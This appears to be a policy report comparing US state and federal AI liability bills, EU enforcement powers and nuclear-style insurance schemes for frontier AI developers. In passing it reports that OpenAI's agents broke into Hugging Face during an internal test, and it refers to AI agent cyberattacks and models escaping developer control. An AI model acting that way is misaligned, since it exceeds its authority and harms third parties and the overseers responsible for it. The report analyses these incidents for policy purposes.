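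New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 with the same 72-hour deadline. According to CSIS, both states also require outside audits, but neither licenses the auditors, sets standards for their independence or gives their findings any legal effect. Presumably, a developer could still release a model that an auditor had found unsafe.

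The European Commission has much broader powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The maximum fine for developers of these models is usually 3 percent of annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter sales rate. The 7 percent that CSIS gives as the Act's maximum fine applies to banned uses of AI.

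| Authority | Start | What it can compel | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 2025, under its present name | Nothing | No |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Nothing | No |
| Commerce export controls | First used on Anthropic's models in June 2026 | An end to foreign access | In practice, yes |
| California law | January 2026 | Published safety plans and incident reports | No |
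| New York law | January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports and audits | No |
| Illinois law | Signed July 2026 | Incident reports and audits | No |
| European Commission | August 2026 | Documents, access for testing and safety measures | Yes, in the EU |

The Commission is the only authority in the table that can both inspect a frontier model and order it off the market for safety reasons. But it can't license a model before release, and its orders apply only in Europe. Congress could hardly ask Americans to give up claims for damages in return for oversight by a foreign regulator that isn't accountable to them.

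### How this compares with a license

A utility can't run a reactor until the regulator grants a license, and a company can't sell a vaccine until the FDA approves it. Both have to provide evidence of safety first. An AI company can release its model unless someone stops it. The government has to find the problem, and by then many people may be using the model.

The difference matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose regulators have four weeks to examine a model and can't tell whether it would help someone attack a power grid. Under a licensing system, they can withhold approval until the developer provides better evidence, but the current American system lets the developer release the model when the four weeks end.

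However, a license for public release wouldn't cover harm done before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Unlike a vaccine, which generally can't hurt the public while it is in the laboratory, a model with internet access may do harm before anyone sells it. The closest nuclear comparison is loading the fuel, which is when a reactor becomes dangerous. Some AI models may reach the equivalent point during training or testing, so a regulator would need to inspect developers well before release.

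The United States doesn't meet the fifth condition. Officials have found a way to stop a model, but no agency has the power to both license models and inspect developers. It's less clear whether this rules out a liability bargain.

### Can a bargain create the regulator it needs?

One view is that Congress shouldn't limit liability until there is a working regulator. Bessent told the House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate." He seems to trust lawsuits too much when it comes to catastrophes, since a developer can't pay more than it has. But without a regulator, a liability cap would weaken one of the few existing restraints.

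The timing could also hurt victims. A liability cap can take effect the day the president signs it, while a new agency has to hire experts, write standards and withstand lawsuits. Even the strongest pending AI bill would delay most of its safety measures for 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. During that time, the public would have given up part of its compensation while most of the promised oversight was not yet in force.

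AI developers might get a liability cap without the oversight meant to accompany it. Internet platforms kept their legal protection after the Supreme Court struck down the restrictions that Congress had passed with it. The same could happen with AI if courts found that a licensing law restricted speech. Congress could guard against this by providing that the liability cap ends if the oversight does.

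The opposing view is that governments shouldn't wait for a good regulator, because the nuclear bargain was made without one. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted the industry it regulated, but Senator Anderson still used the companies' need for liability protection to win safety reforms. If he had insisted on an independent regulator first, he would have lost his best chance to win those reforms.

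This precedent supports making a liability bargain while the regulator is flawed, but not before one exists. When Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability in 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission could already refuse to license a reactor. The 1957 Act also tied the government's indemnity to that license, so a company without one got no protection. Congress could do the same for AI by protecting each developer only after a new agency had inspected it and licensed its model. That would give developers a reason to want the agency to open quickly.

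But Congress may not need to offer anything in return, because a company that publicly asks for regulation can't easily demand concessions for accepting it. During the export dispute, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories said they would carry out its controls and audits whether or not they were required to, and that it might make sense to turn them into law. Thezvi's *AI #197* notes that Amodei published a five-part proposal for AI legislation in early December.

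The developers' consent could still save the government time. The cigarette companies' court victory over the FDA delayed the agency's regulation of tobacco by nine years. A delay like that would matter far more for AI, because developers replace their models often. Congress can create an agency without the industry's agreement, but it can't make companies admit inspectors before the law requires it or give up their right to challenge the agency's rules.

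## Bills of 2025 and 2026 that would trade oversight for legal protection

Congress can regulate frontier developers without their consent, but many of the bills lawmakers drafted in 2025 and 2026 offered developers legal protection in exchange for accepting oversight. A few would have protected them from lawsuits by injured people, but most would have protected them from state regulators. In public debate, people often treat these two protections as the same thing.

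Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital in Chicago and several patients die. If Illinois has given the developer immunity, the families can't collect damages from it. If Congress has preempted the Illinois law on reporting AI incidents, the developer doesn't have to report the accident to the state. If Congress has passed an antitrust waiver, the developer can discuss the accident with its competitors without risking a suit for collusion. The families can still sue in the last two cases.

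### Illinois SB 3444: immunity for the largest disasters

The clearest offer of immunity came from Illinois, where Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by its frontier model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website.

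The bill defined critical harms as events such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, or the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). It applied to models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, which would include models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

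Recklessness is worse than negligence and usually means ignoring a known serious risk. A developer that skips a safety test to meet a deadline may be negligent, while one that runs the test, learns that its model can help someone make a dangerous virus and releases it anyway is probably reckless. If an epidemic resulted, only the second developer could have been held liable under SB 3444.

This could have discouraged testing, because a company that never looks for a danger can more easily deny knowing about it. The published protocol might have helped a little, since outsiders could have checked whether the company had promised to test for that danger.

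The threshold would also have let a developer owe less for causing more harm. Suppose a careless developer's model kills 99 people, injures nobody else, and a court awards $5 million for each death. The developer owes $495 million. If the model kills one more person, the harm becomes critical and the developer owes nothing. Under a liability cap, the developer would still have paid up to the limit. The official summary of SB 3444 includes no insurance requirement or compensation fund, so the victims of a disaster would have lost their claims against the developer and received nothing in exchange.

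The duties would have added little work for the largest developers. California already required them to publish safety plans. A developer could also have met SB 3444's requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Developers that sell their models in Europe have to follow the EU's rules anyway.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said this kind of approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. The bill fits that argument in one respect, since it would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

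Under a patchwork of state laws, a company has to follow many different sets of rules. This is a reason to have common safety requirements, but it doesn't explain why victims of negligence should lose their claims. If Illinois alone had granted immunity, liability law would have become more uneven, because the same mistake could have bankrupted a developer in Indiana and cost it nothing in Illinois.

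The Illinois Senate referred SB 3444 to its Assignments Committee on the day Cunningham filed it. In July the state instead enacted SB 315, its law on incident reports and outside audits. Although the auditors are unlicensed, that law provides more oversight than SB 3444, which would have let developers describe their own precautions.

### Private verifiers and who chooses them

CSIS recommends that governments license independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that check AI systems against risk standards. Its main reason is that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the customers' safety controls exist.

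Some state lawmakers have treated private verification as a basis for legal protection. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private verifiers. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could then defend itself by showing that one of these verifiers had certified its model. Ohio's HB 628 and a pilot program in Connecticut also involve private verifiers.

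A defense of this kind would cover many more lawsuits than SB 3444, because it isn't limited to disasters. But it would require more of the developer, because someone outside the company would have to examine the model.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes about AI liability, has objected that developers would choose their own verifiers. Suppose one verifier takes three months and often demands changes, while another takes two weeks and rarely does. If both certificates provide the same defense in court, most developers will choose the second verifier, and the first will have to relax its standards or lose customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities.

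The reply to Weil is that the government would license the verifiers and could withdraw the license of one that approved unsafe models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, made a related argument about a federal bill that had no licensing. He said this would lead auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

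Bullock sees licensing as the bare minimum, and it might not be enough. A state can easily tell that a verifier is lax after a model it certified causes a disaster, but by then the developer already has its defense. To find out earlier, the state would need staff who could test models themselves, and a shortage of such staff is one reason to use private verifiers. The government could instead assign a verifier to each developer, which would answer Weil's objection more directly.

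Insurers might also help keep verifiers strict, because an insurer that relied on a lax verifier's certificate could lose money. But the largest specialist policies for businesses cover at most about $50 million, so the insurer would have less reason to care whether the verifier had looked for dangers that could cost billions.

Lawmakers can also create licensed verifiers without giving developers a defense in court. The law is then ordinary regulation, and developers have to decide whether a certificate is worth having for other reasons, such as cheaper insurance or customers' trust.

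### The RISE Act: immunity when professionals use AI

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, a federal immunity bill for AI developers. The bill, *S. 2081* (U.S. Senate, 2025), covers errors by an AI product that a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses while serving a client. If a doctor relied on an AI system that missed a tumor, the patient could sue the doctor for malpractice but usually couldn't sue the developer.

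To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. It would also have to publish the model specification. It could leave out trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and it would have to explain each omission in writing. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and appropriate uses. The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

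The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new way the product could fail. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity for later harm that the missing update caused. Suppose a developer learned on March 1 that its system misread scans of children. A child misdiagnosed on March 15 might have no claim against the company, unless staying silent for two weeks counted as reckless. A child could sue if misdiagnosed in April because the doctor still hadn't received a warning.

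The RISE Act offers a more reasonable exchange than SB 3444. A doctor can use the disclosed list of known failures to decide when to trust an AI system, which may prevent some of the errors that patients could no longer sue the developer over. Patients can also still sue the doctor. But a doctor who used the system with reasonable care may owe nothing, and then the patient bears the loss even if the developer was careless.

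The protection would matter most in medicine, because under current negligence law a client who loses only money through a lawyer's AI system probably has no claim against the system's developer anyway. The immunity would not cover a developer whose model escaped its control or helped someone attack a power grid, since neither case involves a professional serving a client.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It named December 1, 2025, as its starting date, and Congress hadn't passed it by then.

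### Preemption in the House and Senate bills

The main federal bills of 2026 offer developers a different concession, relief from state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use the models.

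In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models used only inside the company. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), they would also have had to follow those plans, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day, or about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue at its third-quarter rate.

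This preemption clause doesn't appear to limit damages. Negligence law applies to everyone, so it doesn't specifically regulate AI development, and a state law on who pays after an accident probably doesn't either. The draft could still have made some lawsuits harder to win. In many states, a victim can use a company's violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence. If Congress overrode the state law, the victim would have to point to a violation of the federal rules instead, which would be a disadvantage wherever those rules were weaker.

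Most critics of the draft objected to the loss of state regulation. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. Trahan's office replied that the transparency, audit and whistleblower rules would work better nationally, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them.

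The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). As introduced, it would bar states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

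By November, Trahan was offering developers much less. Her published outline would let states keep laws that protected people better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer would then have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state rules, so it would get little relief from the patchwork of state laws. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. In 1998, senators similarly kept the cigarette companies' concessions but removed much of the protection the companies wanted.

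The AI Kill Switch Act would offer developers even less. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after certain incidents, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's account of the bill mentions no protection for developers in return. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, a gap that matters because the Hugging Face breach began in a test.

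In separate talks in September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would impose a "duty of care" on developers, according to CNA. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. The bill would also preempt state laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

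Developers might owe more in damages than they do now if victims could sue under the duty of care, but victims' rights might stay much the same if only the government could enforce it. By late November Cruz was hoping for an agreement in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, would combine limited preemption with more liability. It would require developers and businesses that use AI to prevent foreseeable harm, and would let states give people greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

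### What Anthropic's draft would protect it from

Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report major incidents and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

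The government could stop a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster above the draft's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before suspending the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

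Illinois's SB 3444 and Anthropic's draft both use a threshold of $1 billion in damage, but to opposite effect. Under SB 3444, crossing it would have ended the developer's liability for negligence, whereas Anthropic's draft lets the government act on the risk of crossing it, before the damage happens.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that the threshold doesn't absolve companies (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Common law is the law judges have developed through their decisions, and it includes most negligence law. If Cimino is right, the draft doesn't limit damages at all.

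But courts can also order a company to stop doing something dangerous, and Anthropic's draft would restrict that power. Hashim reports that the draft was written to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risks. According to thezvi, eight states have asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. The draft might prevent a state court from granting such a request, while leaving people free to seek damages after an accident. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, concluded that the draft would probably make it harder for courts to block a frontier model.

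Under the draft, the federal judge would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm the public might suffer if the model stayed in use. The evaluators would register with Commerce but certify themselves, and Commerce couldn't set standards for them.

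Anthropic had some reason to want protection from sudden orders, after the Commerce Department's export controls led it to take its best models off the market for 18 days in June. Losing half its revenue for 18 days would cost the company about $1.7 billion at its third-quarter rate, more than its copyright settlement. A frontier developer may therefore have more to fear from an official who can force its product off the market than from most lawsuits.

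Bullock was more sympathetic to the draft than Calvin was, calling it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" in comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. He still considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, and thought new bills should go further because the politics had shifted toward safety since July.

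The draft also seems to break a condition Anthropic had set for itself. The company's June policy framework opposed preemption unless Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores quoted the framework when he publicly criticized the draft, which he said was weaker than the framework and, in some places, weaker than existing state laws. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the preemption language to leave states a larger role and was working on stricter reporting and evaluator requirements.

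Critics who called the draft soft on industry had a fair point about regulation, but that doesn't show that Anthropic was asking for immunity. The table separates the proposals' effects on damages from the other protections they offer.

| Proposal | What developers would gain | What they would accept | Would it limit damages? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for critical harms, unless intentional or reckless | Published safety protocol and transparency report | Yes, completely for those harms | Sent to committee in February; Illinois enacted SB 315 in July |
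| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professionals' work, unless reckless or willful | Published documents and warnings to professionals | Yes, for professional use | No law |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Relief from some state duties | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Apparently not | Trahan is rewriting it to keep stronger state laws |
| Senate talks | Relief from some state laws | A duty of care and a federal power to block models | Apparently not, and it might increase them | No agreement |
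| Anthropic's draft | Relief from some state laws and limits on orders to stop a model | Safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluators | No, according to Anthropic | Anthropic is revising it |

### What Bessent refused and what developers had requested

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the administration's clearest refusal of liability protection in September 2026. He told the House committee that Congress shouldn't give AI companies "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop. He described the companies as saying they would all like to slow down but wanted a liability waiver first.

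That description seems to confuse liability for injuries with the antitrust waiver in Dario Amodei's slowdown plan. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety without risking accusations of collusion.

An antitrust waiver protects companies from a kind of liability, so Bessent's words may be literally true. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. People who win private antitrust suits can collect three times their losses, so a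 waiver could be worth a lot of money.

However, Bessent justified his refusal by saying that AI's creators should be liable for what they build, which is an argument about injuries. A week later, according to Pringle, he told CNBC that the government wouldn't take over responsibility from the companies. Taking it over would be an indemnity, which neither Amodei's waiver nor Anthropic's draft would provide. Bessent also said that the companies "can slow down any time they want to". Any one of them can, but the consumers' lawsuit shows why they might hesitate to agree to slow down together.

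Congress has passed a narrow antitrust waiver before, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The Great American AI Act draft would have extended that law through fiscal 2035, Roll Call reports. A similar law for AI safety could specify which subjects competitors may discuss. It would be harder to write if the companies also wanted to agree on how fast to release their products, because antitrust law is meant partly to stop competitors from limiting output.

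Hawley rejected the antitrust waiver too. PYMNTS reported that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worried the waiver could strengthen the largest developers. This concern about competition is reasonable, and it would apply even if developers remained fully liable for every accident.

Bessent's complaint fits OpenAI's position in Illinois much better than it fits Amodei's plan. OpenAI had supported SB 3444, which would grant immunity for negligence that caused a catastrophe. It had also asked the White House in 2025 for protection from copyright claims. Bessent may have known of private requests too, since officials often met with the companies.

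### Arguments from uncertainty, insurance and exit

The people promoting these bills seldom use the arguments that helped the nuclear and vaccine industries. OpenAI reportedly argued for SB 3444 by pointing to inconsistent state rules. Obernolte described the Great American AI Act draft as a way to encourage innovation, protect Americans and keep the country's lead in AI. Cimino defended Anthropic's preemption clause as part of a stronger national standard. None of them is reported as saying that developers would stop work without legal protection, or that developers needed it because insurers wouldn't cover them.

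The RISE Act's findings claim that unclear liability for AI errors discourages professionals from using AI. This may well be true, since a hospital that doesn't know who would pay for a misdiagnosis has a reason to wait. But the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would make it easier to sue developers, is also presented as a remedy for unpredictable liability. Uncertainty is a good argument for settling the law but not for immunity in particular, since a rule that made developers always pay would be equally clear.

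CSIS argues from a lack of insurance. It says that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, and it recommends preparing a federal backstop for AI catastrophes, along with licensed verifiers. It is mainly concerned that businesses would stop adopting AI, and it doesn't threaten that developers would leave the market.

Anthropic warned investors about the insurance shortage in its prospectus in late October, after circulating its draft bill. Cimino's defense of the draft, as thezvi quotes it, doesn't mention insurance. Perhaps the company thought asking for financial protection was politically hopeless after Bessent's statements. It may also have cared more about keeping its models on the market.

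### Bills that would make developers pay more

While some lawmakers were offering protection, others were trying to widen liability. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. A developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken every possible precaution.

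The bill would fill several gaps in current law. Its definition of harm includes financial losses, so a business that lost money in a cyberattack could have a claim even if nobody was hurt and nothing was physically damaged. A product could also count as defective if it was dangerous when misused in a foreseeable way, which would weaken OpenAI's argument that it isn't responsible for other people's crimes.

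It would also forbid contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability toward the businesses that use its models. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI's usual limit, one year's payments, was unreasonable, but a customer whose losses were a hundred times that amount would have a good argument that it was.

A court could consider a developer's compliance with safety rules but still find its product defective. If Congress passed both the AI LEAD Act and the FRONTIER Act, a developer could complete every audit and still have to pay for an accident. States could also adopt stronger protections.

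The AI LEAD Act also deals with judgment-proof developers, but in a way that could hurt their customers. If a developer became insolvent, victims could make the business that used its model pay instead. For example, if a disaster bankrupted the developer, a bank whose AI agent had caused part of the damage might owe victims for that part of their losses. The bank could try to recover the money from the developer, but little would be left to collect, and the bank's insurance might exclude AI.

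Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, criticized the bill's findings for referring to teenagers who died after AI chatbots exploited them, when no court had yet decided whether the companies were liable for such deaths. This objection concerns the evidence behind the bill, and Congress doesn't need a court ruling to change the law.

The summer's cyberattacks led to narrower proposals. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act. Both would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring. At a hearing on September 30, several senators from both parties supported civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

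Hawley's plan would make companies pay for designing agents recklessly and users pay for deploying them recklessly, MeriTalk reports. Prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards.

SB 3444 also used recklessness as its dividing line, although it was an immunity bill and Hawley's is meant to be tough on developers. The two differ in how they would change existing law. SB 3444 would have removed negligence claims that disaster victims already had, while Hawley's plan would create claims for some victims who probably lack them today, such as businesses that lose money when an AI agent breaks into their systems. Those businesses would be better off with a right to sue over recklessness, though they would still get nothing if the developer had only been careless.

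Outside Congress, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has written a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. It would leave existing negligence and product claims in place, allow class actions and give people six years to sue after discovering an injury. It would also void contracts that require others to indemnify a developer, so it couldn't make its customers pay the claims.

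Congress had passed none of the federal bills by early December 2026, and any that don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A Republican president could still veto their bills. But Bessent and Hawley have both opposed giving the companies legal protection, so developers can't count on Republicans to block a stricter liability law.

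Most proposals so far have offered developers relief from state regulation or from liability they already face. If strict liability looked likely to pass, Congress could instead offer to exempt developers that accepted licensing and inspections. Those developers would avoid the stricter standard, and victims would keep all their present rights.

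## Proposed nuclear-style liability schemes for AI

Researchers and insurers have proposed AI liability schemes that are closer to the Price-Anderson Act than most bills in Congress are. These schemes combine compulsory insurance, industry funds, government guarantees and sometimes a cap on what developers owe. None depends on a company threatening to stop work. The case for them is that a bankrupt developer can't pay its victims, and that the government would probably have to help those victims anyway.

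Trout and colleagues argue that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold aid after a disaster, so they are already the insurers of last resort, but developers pay nothing for this protection. A government that agreed in advance to cover the largest losses could ask for security measures, disclosure and premiums in return.

Cristian Trout wrote or co-wrote many of these proposals: a 2024 plan for compulsory insurance, a 2025 case for a specialist insurer, the July 2026 industry report and a September 2026 article on an insurer owned by developers. His employer, AIUC, could gain business from such laws. In 2024 he was an independent researcher funded by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which also supported his 2025 article, as did the Centre for the Governance of AI. Agreement among these papers is therefore weak evidence that the idea would work.

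### Compulsory insurance with a cap

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes special liability rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law would define these events, perhaps by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure or the damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable, and victims could sue no other company. The law would cap the developer's total liability and require the developer to insure against it.

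Trout argues that a liability cap can leave victims better off, because bankruptcy already limits what they can collect. If a company has $10 billion in assets and the law sets a cap of $50 billion, all of it insured, victims of a very large accident could collect five times as much as they could from the company's assets alone.

He suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making developers more careful. In 2024 that figure may have seemed safely above what an AI startup could pay. Anthropic has since accumulated about $237 billion, so a $200 billion cap would now protect some of its money from victims' claims. Trout wants the cap to be well above what developers could pay themselves, which would now require a cap far above $200 billion, and insurers couldn't come close to covering that.

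Compulsory insurance may not need a liability cap, because an insurance policy has its own limit. States require drivers to carry a minimum amount of insurance without capping what a careless driver owes. Congress could similarly require AI developers to carry $20 billion of coverage and leave them liable for anything above that. Trout's worry that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap is much more convincing if developers have to insure their entire liability.

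Compulsory insurance could also correct developers' overconfidence. Suppose five developers' estimates of their yearly chance of causing a disaster range from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. The company with the lowest estimate may invest fastest and win the market, even though it has probably underestimated the danger. An insurer that based premiums on its own estimate would make that company pay for the risk before a disaster happened.

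*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests rewarding developers that voluntarily adopt strict safety documentation with a liability cap. A federal body would certify them. One of the paper's four authors works for Hugging Face. The reward might be too small to matter, since a $10 billion cap saved the smaller company in the earlier hypothetical only 0.2 percent of its revenue. Kierans and colleagues also acknowledge that a liability cap doesn't limit the actual damage.

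### An insurer owned by the developers

In a 2025 article, Trout examines when insurers inspect and advise companies enough to outweigh the carelessness that insurance can encourage. He thinks insurers can help most with catastrophes that harm people who aren't the insured company's customers. Those people can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, as injured customers may do.

He therefore proposes a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A developer could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer it owns, that covered only itself. Ideally, the developers would buy their cover from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Because a disaster caused by one member would lose the others money, they would have a reason to check each other's work.

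In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist propose that a mutual enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. They object that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC. Dattani also sits on the board of METR, and Kvist is a former Anthropic employee, according to the author notes in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist.

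The nuclear industry provides some support for this idea. Utilities that belong to its mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. In one case Trout describes, a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

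AI developers may find it harder than the nuclear industry did to police one another. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so one developer could use a safety review to delay a rival's product, or developers could agree to review each other leniently. Trout also attributes the nuclear industry's success partly to a constant threat of government action, and no American agency has a nuclear regulator's powers over AI developers.

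### Who would pay for a $50 billion loss

Trout and colleagues suggest three layers of funding, with private insurers paying first, the industry second and the government last. CSIS interprets their proposal as roughly $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. These amounts are tentative, because Trout and colleagues label the proportions in their diagram illustrative and use the $500 million figure in their text for the private layer of the nuclear scheme.

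Suppose the pool is $20 billion, five developers share its cost equally, and one developer's model causes $50 billion in damage. Private insurers would pay the first $500 million, each of the five developers would pay $4 billion, and the government would pay the remaining $29.5 billion.

The table compares this with ordinary liability for a developer that has $237 billion, assuming that victims could prove their claims and that no other creditors were competing for the money.

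| Source of payment | $50 billion loss | $500 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Layered scheme: private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Layered scheme: industry pool (assumed size) | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Layered scheme: government | $29.5 billion | $479.5 billion |
| Ordinary liability: the developer | $50 billion | $237 billion |
| Ordinary liability: left unpaid | Nothing | $263 billion |

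After the $50 billion accident, the scheme might pay victims sooner but not more. It would mainly benefit the developer that caused the damage, which would owe $4 billion instead of $50 billion. After the $500 billion accident, victims would receive $263 billion that the developer could not have paid.

A legislature could keep the second benefit and give the developer a smaller subsidy by requiring the responsible company to pay from its own assets before the government paid anything. In the smaller accident, that company would owe the $29.5 billion above the pool, and taxpayers would owe nothing.

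The industry pool also has only five developers, each of which would owe $4 billion (about three weeks of Anthropic's revenue), whereas the nuclear scheme spreads the cost of an accident across 95 reactors. A disaster might also scare customers and investors away from the whole industry, so OpenAI, which is already losing billions of dollars every quarter, might struggle to pay its share. Collecting the money in advance would be safer, but a large fund could take years to build.

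*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that investors supply some of the money through catastrophe bonds. Investors might put $1 billion in a trust and earn a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happened, they would lose some or all of their money, which would go toward claims. Reti and Weil think the bonds could also push developers to adopt tougher safety standards. Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, are more cautious. They note that such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover, and that investors would know much less about the risk than developers.

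### What the government could ask for

Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that developers pay the government fees based on how risky they are. The fees would then help pay for research to reduce those risks, using a matching formula called quadratic financing. In its basic form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

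total funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

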